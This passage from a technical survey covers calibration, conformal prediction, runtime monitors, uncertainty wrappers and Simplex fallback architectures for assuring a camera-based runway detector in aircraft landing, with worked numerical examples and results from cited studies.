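Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the networks of the time were systematically overconfident. A simple remedy they tested is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a constant T before the softmax:

p = softmax(z / T)

Developers choose the T that minimises the average of −ln(score of the right class) on held-out images. With T = 2, the logits 4 and 0 become 2 and 0, and the top class's score falls from 0.98 to 0.88. Dividing the logits by T doesn't change which class scores highest, so accuracy stays the same. Adel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, note that checking calibration requires additional labelled data not used for training. That data should also be separate from the images used to choose T.

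Newer networks can instead give confidence scores that are too low. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) reports this for ConvNeXt, a recent image classifier, which had an ECE of 0.094. Temperature scaling reduced this to 0.016. However, it uses the same constant for every image, so it cannot lower the scores only for images with glare.

### Calibration when conditions change

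In the classic paper *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) showed that calibration degrades under distribution shift. They tested several methods on increasingly corrupted images, and calibration got worse for all of them. Good calibration on clean images did not ensure good calibration on corrupted ones. Deep ensembles generally held up best.

Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, followed the same protocol with a standard network on CIFAR-10 and on its most severely corrupted version:

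| Method | Accuracy, clean | ECE, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | ECE, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 0.034 | 55.8% | 0.323 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.6% | 0.021 | 57.8% | 0.251 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 0.007 | 57.5% | 0.206 |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 0.032 | 54.7% | 0.308 |

The deep ensemble was almost perfectly calibrated on clean images, but its scores were off by about 21 percentage points on corrupted ones. BatchEnsemble, whose members share most of their weights to save memory, did little better than a single network because its members made nearly the same predictions.

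Artificial corruptions may not resemble real changes, so Roschewitz and colleagues tested 420 models on eight tasks with real changes. Four of the tasks were medical, with changes such as a new scanner, a different tissue stain or another patient population. Combining three models into an ensemble improved calibration under shift with every correction tested. For single models, adding some unrelated photographs of textures to the calibration set helped most. This worked even for medical images, but it often worsened calibration in the original conditions and was not useful for ensembles.

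A correction fitted to normal conditions can also worsen calibration when conditions change. Hekler and colleagues found that temperature scaling increased the ECE of EVA, another recent classifier, by 0.034 at the highest of five corruption levels. Corruption tends to reduce accuracy more than it reduces the scores. If a model's scores start too low, its accuracy can fall somewhat before it becomes overconfident. Temperature scaling removes this margin by raising the scores to match accuracy under normal conditions.

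The same team retrained four types of network on breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, skin images and retinal scans. Convolutional networks were the best calibrated on all four kinds of image. On corrupted skin images, calibration error grew with classification error for every type of network, including the newer ones whose calibration had withstood corruption on ImageNet. Calibration results from everyday photographs are therefore weak evidence of how well calibrated a network will be in a medical device or a landing aid.

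### What a calibrated score adds to a safety claim

A calibrated score is reliable only across groups of outputs, and only while the mix of operating conditions matches that in the calibration data. It improves safety only if the system uses it, for example to trigger a fallback when the score crosses a threshold, or in a filter that combines several sensors.

A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining measurements, gives more weight to those with smaller variance. In an invented example, the standard deviation is 3 metres for the camera's estimate of sideways position and 4 metres for satellite navigation's. The camera gets a weight of (1/3²) / (1/3² + 1/4²), or 64%. If fog increases the camera's typical error to 15 metres but its predicted standard deviation stays at 3, the filter still gives it a weight of 64%, when it should get only about 7%.

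Klushyn and colleagues found that their model's predicted spreads matched its errors well on their landing images. But in a foggy approach to Charlotte, in conditions unlike the training data, the model failed in several frames, and the predicted spreads did not consistently reveal the failures. They do not give a failure rate, but this one sequence shows that good calibration on familiar images does not automatically carry over to unfamiliar ones.

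Their calibration check also includes only runways that the model found, since a missed runway has no position error to measure. A claim based on it therefore does not cover missed runways or boxes on taxiways. The spreads were less accurate for the aircraft's position than for the corners in the image, partly because the calculation treats the camera's own parameters as exact. Developers need to check calibration for the aircraft's position because guidance depends on it.

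Even without any shift, a detector that is well calibrated on average can be dangerously overconfident in a rare condition. In the earlier invented example, glare occurs on one approach in 1,000, and the detector is right on 80% of glare images and 99.5% of all others, or 99.48% overall. If it gives every image a score of 0.995, its ECE is only about 0.0002, but its score in glare is too high by 19.5 percentage points. A representative test of 10,000 images would not reveal the problem, because chance alone typically moves the measured share of right answers by 0.07 percentage points, more than three times the effect of the glare.

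Developers have to measure calibration separately in each hazardous condition. Estimating a model's accuracy in glare to within two percentage points takes about 1,500 independent glare images. If glare occurs on one approach in 1,000, developers must either sample about 1.5 million approaches at random or deliberately collect images with glare.

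## Prediction sets with a guaranteed error rate

Even with calibrated scores, a system must still decide what to do with a score of 0.8. Conformal prediction instead replaces the model's single answer with a set of answers just large enough to contain the right one with a chosen probability. This guarantee holds regardless of the model's accuracy, and developers can apply the method to a trained network without retraining it.

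### The algorithm

Split conformal prediction, the most common version, needs n labelled examples that played no part in training. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give these steps:

1. Choose an error rate α and a nonconformity score s(x, y), which is larger the worse the answer y fits the model's output for the input x.
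2. Compute the score of the right answer for each of the n calibration examples.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one with rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, rounded up to a whole number, as the threshold q.
4. For a new input x, output every answer y with s(x, y) ≤ q.

Suppose the runway detector reports the horizontal position of the runway's centre, and the score is the distance in pixels between a candidate position and the predicted one. With n = 999 and α = 0.1, the rank is 1,000 × 0.9 = 900. If the 900th smallest error is 4 pixels (an invented figure), the detector outputs its predicted position ± 4 pixels, which is about ± 9 metres from 2 kilometres away.

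For a classifier, the score can be 1 minus the softmax score of the candidate label. If q is 0.65, the set contains every label with a softmax score of at least 0.35. An object with softmax scores of 0.55 for "runway", 0.40 for "taxiway" and 0.05 for "road" gets the set {runway, taxiway}, which signals to the rest of the system that the model's output does not distinguish between the two.

The interval of ± 4 pixels applies to every image, clear or hazy. If the network also predicts a standard deviation σ, developers can divide the error by σ to get the score, and the interval becomes the prediction ± qσ. With q = 2.1, the interval is ± 2.1 pixels for an image with σ = 1 and ± 10.5 pixels for one with σ = 5. Poor estimates of σ make the intervals less useful, but the guarantee still holds.

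A controller can use such an interval as a safety margin. *Uncertainty-Aware Vision-Based Autonomous Aerial Refueling* (2026) computes a conformal bound on the estimated displacement between an aircraft's refuelling probe and the drogue, the basket the probe must enter, and allows for that much error when planning the docking.

### Why the guarantee holds

The proof requires the calibration examples and the new example to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution (*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, 2025). Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable.

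Rank all n + 1 scores, including that of the new example's right answer. If no two scores are equal, exchangeability makes every rank equally likely for the new one, so it is among the k smallest with probability k/(n + 1). That happens exactly when it does not exceed the kth smallest calibration score. With k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

P(the set contains the right answer) = k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α

For n = 999 and α = 0.1, the probability is 900/1,000, or exactly 90%. Ties can only raise it.

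The shift t* for braking-distance surrogates, described earlier, corresponds to choosing k = n.

### Good and bad calibration sets

The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new images. Developers have only one calibration set, and the coverage it gives, meaning the share of new examples whose set contains the right answer, may be higher or lower. With independent examples and no ties, this coverage follows the distribution

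Beta(n + 1 − l, l), where l = ⌊(n + 1)α⌋

For n = 999 calibration examples and α = 0.1, coverage follows a Beta(900, 100) distribution, with a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,001), or about 0.0095. Roughly 95% of calibration sets therefore give a coverage between 88% and 92%, but nearly half give less than 90%. With only 99 examples, the standard deviation is 3 percentage points.

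*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) uses the lower tail of this distribution to measure the risk that a calibration set gives too little coverage. Developers can reduce that risk by choosing a higher rank. If they take the 916th smallest of the 999 scores instead of the 900th, about 96% of calibration sets give at least 90% coverage.

Measured coverage varies even more, because the test set is also finite. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques F., 2023) derives the exact distribution of measured coverage. With 1,000 examples for calibration and 1,000 for testing, its standard deviation at α = 0.1 is about 1.3 percentage points.

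### Bounding an average loss

Conformal prediction treats a box that cuts off one pixel of the runway as a failure, just like a box that misses the runway altogether. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) replaces this yes-or-no error with any loss between 0 and a maximum B, such as the share of the runway's pixels outside the box. The loss must never increase as a setting λ grows. Here λ could be the margin added to each side of the box. The method picks the smallest λ for which

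(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where Lᵢ(λ) is the loss on calibration example i. The extra B allows for the worst possible loss on the new example. With n = 999, B = 1 and α = 0.1, the calibration losses may add up to at most 99, an average of 0.0991. If the examples are exchangeable, the expected loss on a new one is then at most α.

A 10% bound on the share of missed pixels allows very different failures. Every box could cut off a tenth of the runway, or one box in ten could miss the runway entirely.

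The condition on λ also rules out some useful losses. For example, as a box grows, its overlap with the true box relative to their combined area first rises and then falls. *Conformal Risk Control* constructs losses that violate the condition and whose expected value comes arbitrarily close to the maximum B, whatever α the developers chose. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes one fix, which is to replace each loss with the largest value it takes at λ or any higher setting. This restores the guarantee but can make the sets much larger. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the proof really depends on stability, which means roughly that no single example changes the chosen setting much, so the guarantee may also hold for some losses that violate the condition.

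### Railway signals

Drivers on secondary French railway lines still read signals by eye. For *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control*, Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023) collected 3,414 images from 41 videos filmed from trains and labelled 3,508 signals by hand. They tested three detectors with α = 0.1.

Margins were first added only to boxes that already matched a signal. Stretch measures how much a box grows. It is the square root of the ratio of the new area to the old, so a stretch of 2 makes the sides about twice as long. A version of the detector YOLOv5 trained further on railway images needed the smallest stretch, 1.33, and 94% of its enlarged boxes contained the whole signal. But this guarantee does not cover signals that the detector missed, and YOLOv5 did well partly because it output few boxes.

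The team then applied guarantees to whole images, so that missed signals counted. The first guarantee in the table below requires the boxes to fully cover at least three quarters of the signals in 90% of images. The other two use risk control. One limits the average share of signals that the boxes do not fully cover, and the other limits the average share of signal pixels outside the boxes. Each cell gives the stretch, followed by the measured risk.

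| Detector | Three quarters of signals | Share of signals | Share of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDet | 9.83 (0.10) | 3.22 (0.10) | 1.56 (0.09) |
| YOLOv5, trained further | 25.96 (0.10) | 13.06 (0.10) | 12.25 (0.10) |
| DETR, trained further | 7.74 (0.13) | 3.36 (0.12) | 2.16 (0.12) |

YOLOv5 now needed boxes with sides 12 to 26 times as long, which are useless for finding a signal. Without the extra training, YOLOv5 and DETR could not reach the target with any margin, because they output no box to enlarge in too many of the images with signals. DETR's measured risks above 0.10 are consistent with the theory. The largest, 0.13, is a little more than two standard deviations above the target for test and calibration sets of this size.

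The target is also easier to meet than it looks, because images without a signal count as zero loss. If a third of the images had no signal, a risk of 10% over all images would mean a risk of 15% over the images with one.

### Choosing the boxes and the margins together

A detector outputs only the boxes whose scores pass a threshold, which the railway experiment fixed in advance at 0.3. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) calibrates that threshold too. Its method first lowers the threshold until the detector keeps enough boxes, then chooses the margins and the sets of labels.

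Both steps use the same calibration images, so the second step cannot treat the threshold as fixed in advance. The method therefore computes two thresholds. It calibrates the margins with the stricter one, which keeps slightly fewer boxes, and uses the more lenient one in operation. The guarantee still holds if additional boxes never increase the loss. In practice, an additional box can change which prediction the method pairs with which object, and this can increase the loss. The worst-value repair described above handles this problem.

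They tested the method on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs with 80 classes of object, using 2,500 images for calibration and 2,500 for testing. They allowed a risk of 5% for position and 5% for labels, or 10% in total. The measured total was at most 10% in the main results for the detector DETR, but the size of the sets depended heavily on how the method paired predictions with objects:

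| Pairing by | Boxes per image | Stretch | Labels per box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 26.4 | 1.06 | 44.3 |
| Label | 26.4 | 15.2 | 1.04 |
| Both | 26.4 | 1.40 | 8.7 |

Pairing by position gives tight boxes, but each label set then contains more than half of all labels. Pairing by label gives precise labels but enormous boxes. A runway-only detector avoids this conflict because it has a single label.

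It still has the other weakness, because the guarantee covers missed objects but not false boxes. Keeping 26 boxes per image is an easy way to miss few objects. For a landing aircraft, an extra box on a taxiway could be worse than no box. Angelopoulos and Bates describe Learn then Test, a method that can also limit false detections. It runs a statistical test on each of many candidate settings, corrects for the number of tests, and keeps the settings that pass.

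### Boxes that contain the whole runway

Some landing systems crop the image to the detected box, find the runway's corners in the crop, and compute the aircraft's position from them. A box that overlaps the runway well but cuts off two corners makes the computed position unreliable. In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) applied conformal margins to this problem, using two small YOLO detectors and the LARD images.

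The detectors scored 96.9 and 98.1 out of 100 on average precision, the usual measure. The scores fell to 0.8 and 1.3 when each box also had to contain the whole runway. Adding conformal margins to the boxes raised the scores to between 53 and 57.

With α = 0.3, the boxes had to contain at least 70% of the runways that the detectors found. Measured coverage was 73.9% to 77.1%, with a stretch of only 1.11 to 1.16. Coverage exceeded the target probably because the method calibrates each of the four sides separately at α/4, which preserves the guarantee but usually makes the boxes larger than necessary. In the railway experiment, Andéol and colleagues instead used the largest of the four errors as a single score, which reduced the stretch from 1.88 to 1.53 with DiffusionDet.

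The average margin was 7 to 12 pixels per side, depending on the detector and the type of margin. That is small for boxes that averaged about 190 pixels across. But fixed margins of 10 pixels on the left and 8 on the right would put a box 25 pixels wide around a runway 7 pixels wide. A margin proportional to the box avoids this, although it becomes large close to the runway.

These results show that the method works on runway images, but α = 0.3 is far too high for a landing aid. Up to three in ten detected runways may extend beyond their boxes, and the guarantee again excludes runways that the detector missed.

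### When the average hides fog

The conformal guarantee holds only on average, like the bound for braking-distance surrogates. If fog affects 5% of approaches, the intervals could miss the runway's true position on every foggy approach and still reach 90% coverage overall, with 94.7% coverage on the rest.

The ideal remedy would be conditional coverage, which means coverage of at least 1 − α for every possible input. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) cites proofs that no useful method can achieve this without further assumptions. When inputs vary continuously, any method that achieves it for every distribution must produce intervals of infinite average length. This is because the calibration set almost never contains the exact image being assessed, and without assumptions, even very similar images provide no information about the error on that image.

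Developers can still guarantee coverage for broad groups by calibrating each separately on its own data, with one threshold for fog and another for clear air. At α = 0.1, the fog group needs at least nine examples, and with exactly nine, the threshold is their largest error. Coverage then follows a Beta(9, 1) distribution, so it falls below 80% for about 13% of calibration sets (0.8⁹). Nine images give any method little information about fog, but *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) proposes a different guarantee for small calibration sets.

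The aircraft must also identify which group it is in. It can compute the sun's height from the time and its position, but the invented operational design domain (ODD) given earlier lists no sensor for rain. If a second learned component has to recognise fog, the aircraft will use the wrong threshold when that component makes a mistake. Group-wise calibration also gives no guarantee for a condition that nobody defined as a group.

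### Consecutive frames

Filming twenty landing approaches for one minute each at 30 frames per second yields 36,000 images. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, however, and a detector that mistakes a taxiway for the runway may do so in hundreds of consecutive frames. Frames from old approaches are therefore not exchangeable with those from a new one, and the large number of frames makes the results look more precise than they are.

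*Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) treats a whole trajectory as one example. If the score is the largest error along a landing approach, only the approaches have to be exchangeable, and the frames within each one may depend on one another in any way. This also gives a more useful guarantee for landing, that with probability at least 1 − α the error stays within q at every sampled moment. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) similarly sets a warning threshold so that the system misses at most a chosen share of the trajectories that become unsafe.

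The drawback is that 36,000 images now count as only 20 examples, so the smallest usable α is 1/21, or 4.8%. The threshold also grows, because it has to cover the worst moment of an approach. The calibration flights must also resemble future ones in how the aircraft reacts to the detector. If an autopilot starts using the intervals to steer, the aircraft will follow different paths, and developers may have to calibrate again.

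### Changed conditions

Exchangeability also fails when operating conditions differ from those in the calibration data. If developers know how the mix of inputs has changed, they can weight each calibration example by how much more common its conditions are in operation. Suppose 1% of 1,000 calibration images show fog, but the aircraft moves to a region where the share is 30%. Each foggy image then gets a weight of 30 and each clear one a weight of about 0.71. The usual formula for the effective number of examples gives

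(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ² ≈ 105

so the 1,000 images are worth about as much as 105 equally weighted ones, because ten foggy images carry 30% of the weight. The method also assumes that the relationship between an image and its right answer stays the same. If the calibration set contains no fog at all, there is nothing to weight.

For gradual changes of unknown form, such as a lens that slowly gets dirty, developers can give recent examples more weight. Angelopoulos and Bates state the bound

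coverage ≥ 1 − α − 2 · Σ w̃ᵢ εᵢ

where the w̃ᵢ are weights that sum to slightly less than 1. Each εᵢ measures how far the distribution behind example i lies from the current one, as the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. If every εᵢ is 0.03, a target of 90% becomes a guarantee of about 84%. At α = 0.001, differences of only 0.001 triple the permitted error rate to 0.003. Nobody knows the εᵢ exactly, so developers cannot compute this bound for a real aircraft without further assumptions.

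Adaptive methods instead adjust the threshold during operation. A simple rule is

q_new = q + γ · (miss − α)

where miss is 1 if the last set failed to contain the right answer and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and γ = 1 pixel, the interval's half-width grows by 0.9 pixels after each miss and shrinks by 0.1 after each success. If the threshold stays within fixed limits, growth and shrinkage must balance over time, so the long-run share of misses approaches 10% without any assumption of exchangeability. However, the aircraft must soon learn the right answer, perhaps from a radio landing system, which the airports that most need a camera may lack. The rule also reacts only after a miss, and one miss close to the ground may be too many.

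### Which error rates are within reach

When α is below 1/(n + 1), the required rank exceeds n, and the only set with a guarantee contains every possible answer. An error rate of one in 1,000 therefore needs at least 999 calibration examples, and one in a million needs 999,999. Under certification rules for large aircraft, a failure that could be catastrophic should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Rates per approach and per flight hour are not directly comparable, but the lowest error rate that 999 recorded approaches can support, one in 1,000, is about a million times higher than that limit.

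Even the rate of one in 1,000 is fragile with 999 calibration examples. The threshold is the largest error in the calibration set, so a single badly wrong label can make every interval too wide to use. The true miss rate also exceeds 0.3% for about 5% of calibration sets of this size (0.997⁹⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05). Better detectors make the prediction sets smaller, but they do not reduce the number of calibration examples needed.

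Andéol and colleagues, in the railway paper, think conformal prediction alone is unlikely to reach sufficiently low risk levels. A component can be allowed to fail more often than the whole function if something else catches its errors. But if its intervals miss on one approach in 1,000 and the function may fail on only one approach in a billion, the other safeguards must catch all but one in a million of those misses, including those in fog.

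## Monitoring the component and falling back safely

Any safeguard that catches the detector's errors in flight has to do so without knowing the right answer. A runtime monitor is a mechanism that checks a component's inputs, internal states or outputs during operation and can reject a prediction. With monitors, the runway detector's operating loop might look like this:

1. The camera delivers an image.
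2. A monitor checks that the aircraft is within the operational design domain (ODD).
3. Another monitor compares the image with the training data.
4. The detector outputs a box and a score.
5. Further monitors check the detector's internal activations, its output and the output's physical plausibility.
6. The system accepts the box, rejects it for this frame, or switches to a fallback, such as breaking off the landing and climbing away.

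An ODD monitor can apply fixed rules that engineers know how to verify, such as limits on position and attitude. But the invented ODD given earlier excludes rain and lists no sensor for it, so no rule can enforce that exclusion. Output monitors can reject a box with a low score or a wide prediction interval, but they miss errors that the detector makes with high confidence.

Activation monitors check a network's internal activations for signs of failure. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* proposes discarding a prediction if the activations lack the meaningful features that the network's final stage normally uses. These features can be missing even when the image looks normal and the output is confident.

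A plausibility monitor compares the output with physical knowledge. For example, the width of the box should fit the distance to the runway, and the box should not jump sideways between frames. A steady box on a parallel taxiway can pass both checks. But if the taxiway is 150 metres to the side, the monitor can expose the error by comparing the camera's estimate of sideways position with satellite navigation, which does not depend on the camera.

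### Errors caught and outputs lost

Suppose, with invented figures, that the detector is wrong on a share e = 1% of images. The monitor rejects a share d = 90% of the wrong outputs and, by false alarm, a share f = 5% of the correct ones. For 10,000 images, this gives:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 10 | 90 |
| Correct outputs | 9,405 | 495 |

The undetected errors are e(1 − d) = 0.1% of all images, and the lost correct outputs are (1 − e)f = 4.95%. About 85% of the rejected outputs were correct. A stricter threshold might raise d to 99% and f to 30%, which would leave one undetected error per 10,000 images but lose 2,970 correct outputs. The effect of these losses also depends on when they occur. Losing one frame in twenty may hardly matter, but losing every frame on one approach in twenty forces the aircraft to use its fallback.

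Dario and colleagues measured these quantities for a small runway detector on 2,212 synthetic LARD images. Their ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude. Their input monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and rejected images whose values were extreme compared with those of the training images. The third monitor stored the network's last-layer values for correct training detections, grouped them, and drew the smallest box around each group. In operation, it rejected values outside these boxes.

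An image counted as wrong if the detector missed the runway or drew a false box, and the standard for a correct box was strict. The first two columns of figures below are shares of all images, and the last follows from them:

| Monitors | Undetected errors | Correct outputs lost | Share of rejections that were wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | – |
| ODD | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
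| Input statistics | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Internal features | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

Together, the monitors halved the undetected errors, but mostly by rejecting many images (40.8%). Rejecting the same share at random would have left 12.0% undetected errors. The ODD and input monitors were barely better than chance at finding errors in this test. An ODD check is still necessary, because the evidence for the detector does not apply outside the ODD, even where the detector works.

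The input monitor was more useful on deliberately corrupted images. In the heaviest fog, it cut undetected errors from 29.3% to 1.2%, but it also rejected correct outputs on 66.6% of images. With the strongest noise, the detector was wrong on 81.6% of images, and the internal monitor accepted about 94% of these wrong outputs. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reduce availability too much for use in safety-critical systems.

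### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

The input monitor is a simple form of out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which looks for inputs unlike the training data. Many OOD methods use the network's own internal features z. One computes the Mahalanobis distance from the average training features μ:

D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

The matrix Σ describes how much each feature normally varies and how the features vary together. A deviation of 1 therefore adds much more to the distance in a feature that usually varies by 0.1 than in one that usually varies by 2. The monitor rejects inputs whose distance exceeds a threshold.

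Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor should instead reject an input x exactly when the model's answer f(x) is wrong. They call this out-of-model-scope detection. A monitor that rejects all unfamiliar inputs discards correct answers whenever the model generalises well, and it accepts wrong answers on familiar inputs. The boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is also unclear. In their experiment, brightening a set of test photographs in three steps reduced a classifier's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%, with no obvious point at which the images stopped belonging to the original distribution.

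They tested the argument in 54 scenarios, pairing each of 27 datasets of unfamiliar images with each of two network designs. The unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, had altered brightness or sharpness, or contained small changes designed to fool the network. Because the researchers knew which images were unfamiliar, they could simulate a perfect OOD detector. With new kinds of object, this detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in at least half the scenarios, and it did worse with the other two types of image. They also compared six real monitors, which ranked differently on OOD detection than on error detection.

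The result depends on the proportion of unfamiliar images in the test, and it may be much worse in operation. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 6.3% of familiar images and on every image of a new object. If half the images show new objects, a perfect out-of-distribution detector catches 94% of all errors. If only one image in 1,000 shows one, it catches 1.6%.

Guérin and colleagues also suggest removing misclassified training images before fitting a monitor, because those images are not examples of correct operation. For a box-based monitor, this raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77% and barely changed the share of rejections that were justified. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose monitor thresholds, also evaluates monitors by the errors they reject and the correct predictions they accept.

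This is the right criterion for the safety calculation, but developers can measure error detection only in conditions they have labelled images for. In unforeseen conditions, the unfamiliarity of the input may be the only warning. That is a reason to keep an OOD monitor, but it does not justify assuming a detection rate for the monitor in those conditions.

### Uncertainty wrappers

An uncertainty wrapper sits outside a model and estimates the probability that the model's output is wrong, using factors that people can understand. Kläs and Sembach introduced the method at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering (IESE) in 2019. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) describes its parts. A scope model checks whether the system is where it should be, for example by satellite position. A quality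 model measures conditions such as rain or a dirty lens. A decision tree then uses these conditions to divide the inputs into groups with similar error rates.

Developers next count the errors in each group on fresh, representative data and compute an upper bound on each group's error rate at a chosen confidence level. For a group of 200 independent images with no errors, the method used for the braking-distance surrogate gives a bound of 3.4% at 99.9% confidence (1 − 0.001^(1/200)). In operation, the wrapper finds the group that matches the current conditions and reports that group's bound, which the system can compare with a limit.

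In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) extended the method to series of images. They used photographs of German traffic signs taken from an approaching car and added realistic rain, haze, dirt and other defects to them. The classifier was wrong on 7.89% of single images. Taking a majority vote over the images so far reduced the error rate to 5.57% on average and to 3.69% by the tenth image.

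Their wrapper also uses the number of earlier answers that agree with the vote and how certain those answers were. For 65.9% of cases, it reported an uncertainty of 0.72% at 99.9% confidence. Reaching that bound takes about 960 error-free images if they are independent. But the calibration data consisted of 392 original series, each with 28 sets of added defects, so a thousand images could come from a few signs, and a bound that treats them as independent is too optimistic.

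The tree's sharp boundaries are another weakness. The estimated uncertainty may jump when a pedestrian's distance changes from 14.9 to 15.1 metres, although the image hardly changes. Near a rejection threshold, such a jump could make a landing aid's guidance flicker on and off. Gerber and colleagues tried five smoother alternatives, but all were harder to interpret and needed more computation. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) extended the method beyond vehicles to flow cytometry, a technique for analysing cells.

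### Estimating performance in each situation

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, also estimate performance from the current conditions, but they keep updating the estimates with results from operation. Their method divides the ODD into situations, such as "foggy, dawn or dusk", and counts the component's successes r and failures s in each. The expected success rate E and the remaining uncertainty u are

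E = (r + aW) / (r + s + W)

u = W / (r + s + W)

where a is the success rate assumed before any data arrives, here 0.5, and W = 2 is the weight of that assumption. If the system is unsure which situation it is in, it divides each result between them. For example, with an 80% probability of rain, a failure adds 0.8 to the failures in rain and 0.2 to those in dry weather.

To collect results safely, developers can run the component in shadow mode, in which its outputs do not affect the system. They still need correct answers to compare with those outputs. For the runway detector, they could compute the runway's position in each image once the aircraft has landed, using the recorded flight path and the airport's coordinates.

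Herd and colleagues tested CUBICS on a detector of people in road images:

| Situation | People found | People missed | Expected success rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The overall rate does not show the poor result in fog. With only 22 people, a 95% range for the true rate in fog runs from about 10% to 44%. That range assumes the 22 results are independent, and it could be wider because several people may appear in the same image. A system could avoid relying on the detector in fog until more data is available.

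Each added condition multiplies the number of situations, so a detailed ODD leaves many of them with almost no data. A wrong weather label also counts a result under the wrong situation. When Herd and colleagues deliberately assigned results from clear days to foggy dawns, the estimate for fog rose quickly because there was so little fog data. The method also treats missing a pedestrian in front of the car the same as missing one far away.

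### A simpler controller as the fallback

Rejecting a prediction helps only if the system can continue safely without it. The Simplex architecture pairs a high-performance controller, which nobody can fully verify, with a simpler verified one. A decision module monitors the system and switches to the simpler controller while that controller can still keep the system safe. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) uses Simplex to complement testing and verification while complete verification of realistic learned systems remains infeasible.

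*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a rescue by a system of this general kind, in which the unverified controller was a person. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a tight turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, levelled the wings and pulled up.

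Simplex needs a boundary that the decision module can detect and that lies well before the accident. No controller can stop a car travelling at 100 miles per hour from hitting a wall two feet away. If the brakes slow the car by 8 metres per second each second, it needs v²/(2 × 8), or about 125 metres, to stop, where v is its initial speed in metres per second. The safe states are those from which the fallback can still prevent the accident, and Hobbs and colleagues distinguish them from the larger set of states that have not yet broken a safety rule.

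The switch must also happen early enough. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common method, which shrinks the safe region by the furthest the system can move in one control step. Suppose an aircraft approaches at 70 metres per second on a 3° slope, so it sinks at 3.7 metres per second. If the monitor needs 2 seconds to confirm a fault and the aircraft sinks another 12 metres before it starts to climb, it loses about 19 metres. To stay at least 10 metres above the ground, it must be at least about 29 metres up when the fault appears. Below that height, this fallback cannot protect against a new fault. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (Adhikary and Dey, 2026) notes that existing methods for designing backup controllers do not consider a real-time deadline for the correction. If a pilot has to take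 over, the minimum height must also allow for the pilot's reaction time.

Finally, the fallback must be safe. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original guarantee holds only if both the safety controller and the decision module run correctly. Physical damage can also invalidate the guarantee because, as *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha) explains, the damaged system may behave differently from the one the engineers analysed. For instance, an aircraft with a failed engine may not climb steeply enough to clear a hill. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the backup controller, so even a neural network can serve as the backup. The checks must then be correct and fast enough.

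A faulty runway detector creates a harder problem than a faulty controller, because the decision module may rely on the detector to know where the aircraft is. The module then needs another source of position. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, use lidar, which measures distance with laser light, to check a learned driving system. Their simple geometric detector provably finds any obstacle of height y at distance x if

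y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. This distance limit also determines the highest speed at which the car can always stop in time.

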